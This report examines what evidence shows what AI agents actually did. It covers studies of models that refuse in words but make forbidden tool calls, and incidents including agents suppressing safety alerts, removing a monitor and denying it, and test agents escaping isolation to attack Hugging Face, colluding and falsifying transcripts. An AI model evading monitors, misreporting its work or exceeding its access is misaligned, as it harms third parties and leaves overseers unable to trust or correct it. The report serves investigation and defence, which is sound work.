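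Some GAP cases may not be refusals. In a third of the runs, extra software blocked forbidden calls. A model that tries a call, is denied and tells the user that it can't provide the record has accurately reported a block, but the scoring can count this as a refusal. The published rates for the three prompts add up to about 1,000 GAP cases, while a follow-up analysis that left out the runs with blocking found 511, so about half the cases came from that third of the runs. Models probably refuse in words while making an unblocked call less often than the main figures suggest, although this still happened several hundred times.

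### How often a model uses tools at all

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks far safer than the other models in this study, largely because it called tools less. With the neutral prompt it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. But in 74% of its runs Claude called no tool of any kind. In the remaining 26%, it avoided forbidden calls only about a quarter of the time:

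74% + (24% × 26%) ≈ 80%

GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool calls in about 31% of runs. It called no tool at all in 22% of runs and avoided forbidden calls in 11% of the rest (22% + 11% × 78% ≈ 31%). In runs where they called any tool, all six models usually made a forbidden call.

Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance rather than better judgement. I think this conclusion is stronger than the data support. All these runs contained harmful requests, and the right response to many of them is to call no tools, so leaving out the runs without calls excludes the cases in which a model declined properly. To separate good judgement from a general reluctance to use tools, we would need to know how often Claude called tools for legitimate requests. The study reports only that none of its 648 runs on such requests contained a forbidden call.

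DeepSeek did sometimes simply avoid forbidden calls. It avoided them in 50% of runs with the tool-encouraging prompt, compared with 21% with the neutral one, because it made fewer calls of every kind. Among runs in which it did call a tool, the avoidance rate rose only from 14% with the neutral prompt to 22% with the encouraging one. The researchers couldn't explain why encouraging tool use reduced it.

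### What blocking the calls changed

The blocking software checked each call against a written policy and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, it reduced every model's share of runs in which personal data reached the final answer. The reductions across the six models ranged from 6 percentage points (Claude) to 31 (GLM-4.7). It didn't detectably reduce the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 13 points, so a smaller effect is possible.

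The design made this result very likely, because a model learned about the blocking only when the software denied a call, and by then the run already counted as containing an attempt. To test whether enforcement deters a model, the researchers would have to tell it about the policy beforehand or count its attempts after the first denial. They did notice that models behaved very differently after a denial. Some stopped, while others kept trying through different tools, and in extreme cases a model reported success on a task that the software had blocked.

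In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided not to go along with it, but then requested four production passwords and keys anyway. It reasoned that this would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The access controls did block the requests, and Claude had some reason to expect this, because its system prompt mentioned that tool calls might be denied. But two-thirds of the runs in the study had no blocking, and the same calls would have succeeded in those runs.

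In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) also distinguished attempted violations from completed ones. They put two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, in charge of transfers at a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. In their example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000. With tools, it split the sum into two transfers in one setup and attempted the full amount in another. On tasks that required arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the software blocked them, and completed them in 41% when it didn't.

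Those two percentages are hard to interpret, because few transfers went through even in the setup without blocking. The study's abstract also reports perfect compliance without tools, but its results show Mistral giving advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of text-only cases. The study illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it reliably.

### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open-weight models respond to harmful requests with and without tools. They tested each of 384 requests, covering finance, healthcare, education and law, in three forms: without tools, with tools, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected health data or left out a required approval. *Mind the GAP* scored the words and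 the tool calls from a single run with tools, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as a similar comparison of chat and tool versions.

The study's main measure is the share of requests a model refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With tools, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those, or 52%. The table gives the results without the added pressure. I calculated the last column from the study's other rates.

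| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused in chat than for one it hadn't. Llama's rate was about half as high for refused requests, but Qwen's was only slightly lower, so a chat refusal from Qwen reveals little about what it will do with tools.

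Overall refusal rates are a poor guide for choosing between models. Qwen and Command R refused similar shares of requests in chat, but the requests Qwen refused were five times as likely to end in unsafe tool calls. Tool use again explains part of the difference. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. For harmless requests, it used tools 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

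The added pressure raised Qwen's rate from 52% to 66% but changed the other models' rates by six points or less, so most of the problem appeared without it. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered every model's rate compared with a neutral prompt. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39%, down from 63%.

However, the chat and tool versions also differ in wording, since only the tool versions mention a tool. This may explain some of the difference in results, because naming a tool in a request could prompt a model to use it.

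Some of the runs with tools also contained a refusal. When a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull" a patient's full record, it declined and asked for the patient's ID. In the same response, it wrote a call for the record of patient 12345, an ID the user hadn't given, with protected health data included. In another run, Gemma said it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and wouldn't carry it out, but it had written a valid call. A harness that runs every valid call would have run this one, even if the call was meant as an illustration.

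The researchers recorded the calls without running them, so they measured attempts rather than effects. In a real hospital system, the call for patient 12345 might have failed, or it might have opened an unrelated person's file.

### A refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the five models. They built on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations. To find this direction, they averaged the activations for harmful chat requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

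*r* = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests), scaled to length 1

The strength of the refusal signal for a request is then *r* · *a*, where *a* is the list of activations just before the model starts to respond. The calculation is much like a linear probe's, with *r* in place of the learned weights.

In every model except Llama, the signal was significantly weaker when the model had tools than for the matching request in chat. In all five models, a weak signal predicted an unsafe call. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

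If the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. To test this, the researchers took the signal's value from each chat request and substituted it into the matching run with tools. This prevented 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It also prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few. When the change prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

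A still stronger signal reduced both unsafe and useful tool calls. At the highest strength at which Qwen still wrote coherent text, its unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but its tool use on harmless requests also fell, from 66% to 48%. At a low strength, Mistral's unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% without harming ordinary tool use. The researchers found no strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls without badly damaging either ordinary tool use or the text itself.

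The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than it affects how safely the model acts. But the experiment may have failed to isolate refusal. Removing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but removing the direction used in the experiment made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Removing a true refusal direction should also leave answers to harmless requests almost unchanged, and only Command R's direction passed a test for this. In the other models, the direction probably mixes refusal with something else. Refusal may also depend on several directions, or on layers that the researchers didn't change, so the partial result doesn't rule out a better intervention of the same kind.

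### Harm without a call

Preventing a call achieves little if the model can give the same harmful answer from memory. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured harm by both routes. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages, the address of a page, and one of 296 harmful requests to carry out with its help. The pages were real ones that would help with the request. GPT-4o then judged whether the final response was harmful, regardless of whether the model had fetched the page. Total harm is the sum of the two routes:

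P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 23 of the 296 requests (7.8%), and all 23 resulting responses were harmful. It answered the other 273 requests without fetching anything, and 176 of those answers were harmful (64.5% of the 273, or 59.5% of all requests). In total, 199 of the 296 responses (67.2%) were harmful.

| Model | Fetched the page | Harm after a call | Harm without a call | Total harm |
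|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 0% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 54.4% | 1.4% | 55.7% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |

A test that counted only harm after a call would rank Mistral-7B as by far the safest of the seven models, but by total harm it is the third worst. Mistral-7B is an extreme case, though. Answers without a call added an average of 11.2 points to total harm across the seven, and it accounts for about three-quarters of that. When either Llama model did not make the call, its answer was always harmless.

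The second route exists because the harm here comes from information. A model can't transfer money or open a patient's file from memory, so blocking the tool call would usually prevent those harms.

Nawal and colleagues also examined the 1,274 cases in which the models called the tool for a harmful request. In 33.6% of them, the same turn contained a written refusal. The models wrote these refusals before they had seen the page, so they weren't deciding against sharing what they had read, as some models in *Mind the GAP* may have been. Fetching a public page does little harm by itself, though, whereas requesting a confidential record may already be a violation.

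### Does refusal training carry over to calls?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. They present this as a hypothesis because they observed only the models' behaviour. The other experiments suggest that a model's text and tool calls are loosely connected.

Nawal and colleagues found that all seven models fetched a page at least 95% of the time when asked for a harmless summary of it, but less often when the request was harmful. The topic alone doesn't explain this, because six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time when the researchers kept the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational.

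The researchers also rewrote 147 harmful requests, changing one part at a time. Replacing the requested action, such as explaining how to produce a drug, with a neutral one changed the fetching rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic. The decision to call a tool therefore depends on what the user wants done, although the rewrites also changed the wording and sometimes made the requests less natural.

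The most direct test was to train the models to refuse in plain text and see whether their tool calls changed. The training set had 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 ordinary requests with ordinary answers, none involving a tool. After training, three models fetched pages less often for harmful requests that weren't in the training set, with the rate falling by 19.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo. All three still fetched the page for about 95% or more of the harmless requests, so they hadn't just stopped using the tool.

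The results for the other four models were inconclusive. Llama-3.2-3B fetched pages less often for harmless requests too, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped fetching them for such requests. Qwen2.5 produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, with the same settings, so different settings might have worked better.

Training a model to refuse in words can reduce calls, as it did in three of seven cases, but these results don't show that a developer can rely on it. Even Mistral-Nemo, which improved most, fetched pages for more than a quarter of the harmful requests. Training a model directly on which calls to make might work better, but these experiments didn't compare the two approaches.

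### What about current frontier models?

We can't tell from these studies how often a leading agent of late 2026 would refuse and act anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 have had several successors, and most of the open-weight models were small even when they were new. Nawal and colleagues repeated part of their test on three closed models, which are also no longer current. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 38% and GPT-4.1 for 44%. All three fetched it for at least 93% of the harmless ones.

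The tools were simulated too. In *Mind the GAP*, they returned all their data to anyone who asked, except in the runs with blocking. A real system may have its own permission checks.

The experiments didn't test the classifiers that now protect Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. A classifier that reads tool calls could stop a dangerous call even when the model's text refuses the request. But most of the tasks involved patient records, client accounts or student grades rather than exploits or pathogens. Classifiers for cyber and biology aren't designed to catch a request for a student's file, so an agent in a school depends mainly on its own training and the school's permission checks.

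Developers' own results suggest that newer models behave better than older ones when they can take actions. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult cases based on real conversations, including chats in which the model could act through connected services. It found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, so the improvement should come from the model itself.

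Anthropic reports that in cyber tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful questions somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks at about the same rate. So a change in how a model answers questions doesn't have to come with a similar change in how it handles tasks.

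An overall safety score or refusal rate doesn't show how often a model refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. To measure that, a developer would have to score the text and the tool calls from the same run, as Cartagena and Teixeira did. Their code and data are public, and the whole experiment cost about $120 in API fees, so repeating it on the models people use now would be cheap.

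## What evidence shows what an agent actually did?

When a classifier blocks an answer, the developer can be sure only that this model did not deliver this output at this moment. If the block came partway through a streamed answer, the developer can be sure only that the rest of the text was not delivered. The request may have been harmless, since most blocks may be mistakes, and the user may still have gotten help. An agent may also have taken dozens of actions before the block, whether or not it wrote a refusal at the end. Finding out what it did requires other records, some of which an agent can alter much more easily than others.

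### A run blocked at step six

Suppose the engineer who maintains the image library hands the whole job to an agent running on Fable 5, and a second agent updates the documentation. The main agent's run has eight steps:

1. The agent reads the bug report and the source code.
2. It runs a test on a damaged image file, and the program crashes.
3. It downloads and installs a debugging tool.
4. It starts a script that will keep testing other image files in the background.
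5. It finds a password in an old settings file and uses it to log in to the project's build server, where it looks for earlier crash reports.
6. It starts to write the exploit, and a cyber classifier blocks the output.
7. Opus 4.8 takes over and writes a repair.
8. Opus 4.8 publishes the repair in the project's public repository.

The usage record will contain a block for cyber and a switch to Opus. The engineer had asked for the exploit, but a manager who reads only this record might conclude that the agent tried something risky and the safeguard stopped it. The agent's worst action was probably step 5, when it used a password that nobody had given it. No classifier stopped that, because a single login command looks like ordinary maintenance.

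The harness had already carried out the first five steps, and the block doesn't reverse them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for API developers, gives a similar warning about the company's check for agents that act without authorisation. The check runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before it is flagged, and stopping the request doesn't undo earlier actions. The guide advises developers to keep the tool calls and their application's records, and to have someone compare the agent's actions with the work it was supposed to do.

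We also don't know what the second agent did. It has its own conversation, so it can continue after the main agent is blocked, and the main agent may already have given it the password. Opus 4.8 then acts with whatever permissions the harness gives it. The block on Fable 5 doesn't show whether Opus's repair works or whether anyone had authorised Opus to publish it.

Finally, some activity never passes through the classifier. The script from step 4 is an ordinary program that keeps running without a model. If it filled a shared disk or overwrote someone's files, no classifier would have had any text to check. The same is true of a script that sends requests to another company's model.

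The lack of further blocks in this run doesn't prove to a manager that nothing else happened. Anthropic or OpenAI could fairly say that they built output safeguards to prevent misuse, not to account for an agent's actions. The classifier did its job by withholding an exploit, and it would be unfair to blame it for failing to record step 5.

A block still gives investigators a useful lead, including a time, an account and a subject. In the chikungunya case, it led Anthropic to a platform it hadn't known about, but investigators had to look at much more than the blocked requests to learn what happened there.

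### Who controls the record?

Five kinds of record could help the engineer find out about step 5. The table starts with the record the agent can falsify most easily and ends with the one that is usually hardest.

| Record | Who controls it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong |
| The transcript, with the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results | The developer or user stores it, but the agent and its tools supply most of the content | Programs running outside the conversation, parts lost in a reset, false results from a tool |
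| The harness log, with the time and outcome of each call | Whoever runs the harness | What a program did after the call started it, and anything that bypasses the harness |
| The log of the system that the agent acted on | The owner of that system | Which model acted and why, and events that the system doesn't log |
| A direct check of the effect | Whoever does the checking | Who caused the effect, and actions that change nothing visible, such as copying a file |

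In the engineer's case, the agent's closing summary might be "I fixed the flaw and published the repair." That is true, but it omits the login. The transcript contains the login command, and the harness log shows that it succeeded at 14:02. The build server's own log records a login from the engineer's machine at the same time, after which someone opened three files. A direct check finds all three files in place and unchanged, but without the other records this would be falsely reassuring, because reading a file doesn't change it.

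Some questions can only be answered from a record that is easier to falsify. The server's log is good evidence that the login happened, but only the transcript contains the agent's stated reason for it. The order also assumes that the agent has only the access the engineer intended. An agent with administrator rights on the build server could edit the server's log. A harness log is hardly safer than a transcript if it is stored on the machine where the agent works, so it helps to send a copy to a machine the agent can't reach. The most convincing evidence is a match between records that different people control, such as the two entries for 14:02.

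### Agents that gave a false or incomplete account

Two cases at OpenAI show why an agent's own account ranks last as evidence of what it did. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates them to 3 and 6 October 2026. Both agents were doing routine programming work inside the company, and neither was under attack or trying to attack anyone.

Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two cases from OpenAI's report. In the first, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, into test tasks, and told it not to post anything in Slack. A system that monitors agents for misbehaviour then stalled. The agent at first decided that the instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts, but it later reversed that decision,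 and its subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody got an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

That statement was accurate, but the agent had left out the part that mattered. The researcher could have checked Slack, found no messages and been satisfied.

In the second case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system's code from another project. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent gave the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor. The Astra agent then reported that the work was done, but didn't mention the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

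The two agents had also replaced an automatic test that required the monitor to be present with one that required it to be absent. If the user had distrusted the agent's answer and run the tests, a pass would have meant that the monitor was gone. A test is independent evidence only if the agent can't edit it. To get a reliable answer, the user would have had to read the code changes or check whether the running system was sending anything to the monitor.

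An agent's false statement isn't necessarily a lie, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for either agent's behaviour. It plans more experiments to find out whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. The reason makes no difference to someone who needs to know whether the monitor is running. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts its security team, and no automatic system stopped either run.

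### Session logs from an attacker's server

Sometimes the transcript is the best evidence available. In June 2026, the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. An attacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the group and was using it to attack others. The attacker ran the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, on the server, and both saved their session logs there. The friend copied the attacker's files before cleaning the server.

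The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions, with the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning and any policy violations the safeguards had recorded. Other files on the server documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. Yet the logs contained only ten policy violations, fewer than one per hundred sessions. Nine were for Claude Opus 4.5 and one was for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the attacker continued after them.

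This attacker triggered almost no blocks, which shows that a low block count can be weak evidence of harmless use. The models were at least a generation old, so the case doesn't show how Fable 5's or Astra's classifiers would have done.

The attacker's instructions were often vague, and Claude worked out the details, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). An investigator who read only those instructions, and not the rest of the transcript, would have missed most of the attack.

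The logs were imperfect evidence because the attacker controlled the server and could have deleted or edited them. They also mixed two people's work, because the attacker had copied the whole Claude installation from a software developer's server. By sorting the sessions chronologically, OALABS could see months of harmless website work, a break-in on 2 February and the copying of the installation on 16 February. Someone who assumed that one installation meant one user could have blamed the developer for the attacks. An investigator would still want the victim's own logs to confirm any single break-in.

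This was a lucky find, but Cisco Talos has collected many similar logs, which coding agents leave on the computers where people run them.

### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack

Investigators had far more evidence in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

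OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test to measure what the models could do without them, so the incident isn't evidence that the classifiers failed. OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged the high-risk outputs. That may well be right, but OpenAI made that judgement afterwards, and it doesn't show what the agents would have done if they had been blocked.

Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring data, but when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model the attackers had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The agents had full control of that machine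 and could have altered the logs, so it mattered that Hugging Face could match them with logs from its own platform.

OpenAI had received warnings but had not recognised how serious they were. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff investigated and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

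The companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation. Because each company had collected these details separately, the match was much stronger evidence than either company's records alone.

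Working out why the agents attacked took longer. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first public statement. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then read what the agents had written while they worked. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The only customer content the agents had accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests. That fits both explanations, so Hugging Face's logs couldn't have shown which was right.

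Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators checked the messages and transcripts against each other by taking a random sample of 100 messages and searching the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

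Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the run, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent activity. They included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those. They tested their method on 20 tool calls for which OpenAI could supply the exact time. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody on the team could explain why.

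Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale in the cases the investigators found. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be correct, because an intact log can contain a result that was already false when the harness recorded it. An investigator therefore can't prove what a command did from the transcript alone.

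Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that their search missed more skilful falsification, but they think this is unlikely because they would also have expected to find some cases of middling severity. They are similarly cautious about the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to its host system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages for the investigation. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw an attempt succeed.

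The agents apparently tampered with their transcripts because they believed an automatic scorer would read them and disqualify the agents for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Redwood Research adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. If that's right, a developer who grades agents on their transcripts may give them a motive to falsify the record that investigators will need later.

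The agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, and some wrote openly about faking evidence. This made the investigation much easier, but investigators can't rely on such openness in future cases.

No team could have read all of this material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with the analysis at first, much as other companies' safeguards had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the team access without them. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

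Sol made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an attacking agent had given a malicious code change an innocent-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. An AI analyst's summaries therefore need checking against the original records, just like an agent's account of its own work.

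The investigators also depended on OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from their report, although it didn't pay them. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the broader set on the third visit, and substantially expanded and revised their report. It is still the most detailed account available of the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the quality of OpenAI's response.

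Stored records also let a company look for incidents it has no specific reason to suspect. According to Securonix's *Episode II*, the OpenAI incident led Anthropic to go back through 141,006 of its own evaluation sessions, and in three cases Claude models had reached real organisations.

### Checking a call before it runs

A permission check can stop an action instead of only recording it. Before the harness carries out a tool call, a fixed rule, the user or another model decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person. If the engineer's harness had let the agent connect only to listed servers, and the build server wasn't on the list, step 5 would have failed without the rule having to recognise the login as hacking. The harness could also log the request and the decision, which would give the engineer a record of the blocked attempt.

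A reviewing model can handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing fixed rules, but it is less predictable and makes mistakes. OpenAI's version for Codex, called auto-review, uses a second model to check tool calls that need elevated permissions, and either blocks risky calls or asks the user about them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of the agents' recorded runs. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

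Whether it is enough to catch most dangerous calls depends on how many agents are running and what a single call can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous calls, that its mistakes are independent, and that one block ends the run. An agent that needs ten dangerous calls to complete an attack will almost never succeed. But if 700 agents each make one dangerous call, about 70 of those calls will go through, which is a serious problem if one call can delete a database or publish a password.

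The October cases reflect less well on auto-review than the replayed runs do. OpenAI already required auto-review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, but the agents still suppressed the alerts and removed the monitor. Perhaps the reviewer saw only routine edits to code and settings, which made up most of the work. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring. These should help with this failure, but the next one may involve a security measure that the instructions don't mention.

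A check on tool calls can also miss the activity that a call starts. OpenAI found several other cases in which an agent had launched new software with monitoring switched off, so the company was still monitoring the agent but not the software. The engineer's background script poses the same problem, because the harness approves it once and it then runs for hours. The engineer could limit what the script may read, change and connect to. OpenAI plans to require evidence of adequate monitoring for every category of software that its agents launch, and to shut down automatically anything that falls short.

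Permission checks work only if the agent can't get around them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got past that restriction. OpenAI now uses several independent network controls for high-risk work, so that one failure doesn't give an agent internet access. It has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. By OpenAI's estimate, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the staff on call had let the test continue after the 27 June alert, about two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

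Outside developers have less protection than this. OpenAI has described a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run instead of single actions, but for API customers, coverage depends on how their software connects. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can monitor and stop some kinds of request, can only send an alert for others, and doesn't cover an older interface, Chat Completions, at all. Even for covered requests, OpenAI advises developers to require human approval for actions with serious consequences.

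### Deadlines for incident reports

New laws rely on developers being able to work out what happened fairly quickly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers of frontier models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. The Hugging Face attack may or may not count as critical under either law, but its timeline gives an idea of how much a company might know by each deadline.

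A 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July, when the two companies linked their investigations, would have fallen on 23 July. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly named Hugging Face as the victim and GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. It attributed the attack to a search for test solutions, an explanation that Wijk and colleagues later revised. OpenAI first mentioned in its public updates on 28 July that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

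A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, between the outside investigators' first and second visits. At that point they had seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. The figures of 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack appeared on 26 August. A report filed on time under either law would therefore have been incomplete, and regulators would have needed later updates to get an accurate account.

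Companies also have to keep the records long enough. OpenAI's investigation traced the agents' first message on an improvised board to 12 May, 69 days before the companies connected the two cases. If OpenAI had applied Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for customer traffic to its internal tests, and nothing had flagged those first messages, they would have been deleted by mid-June, before the attack began.
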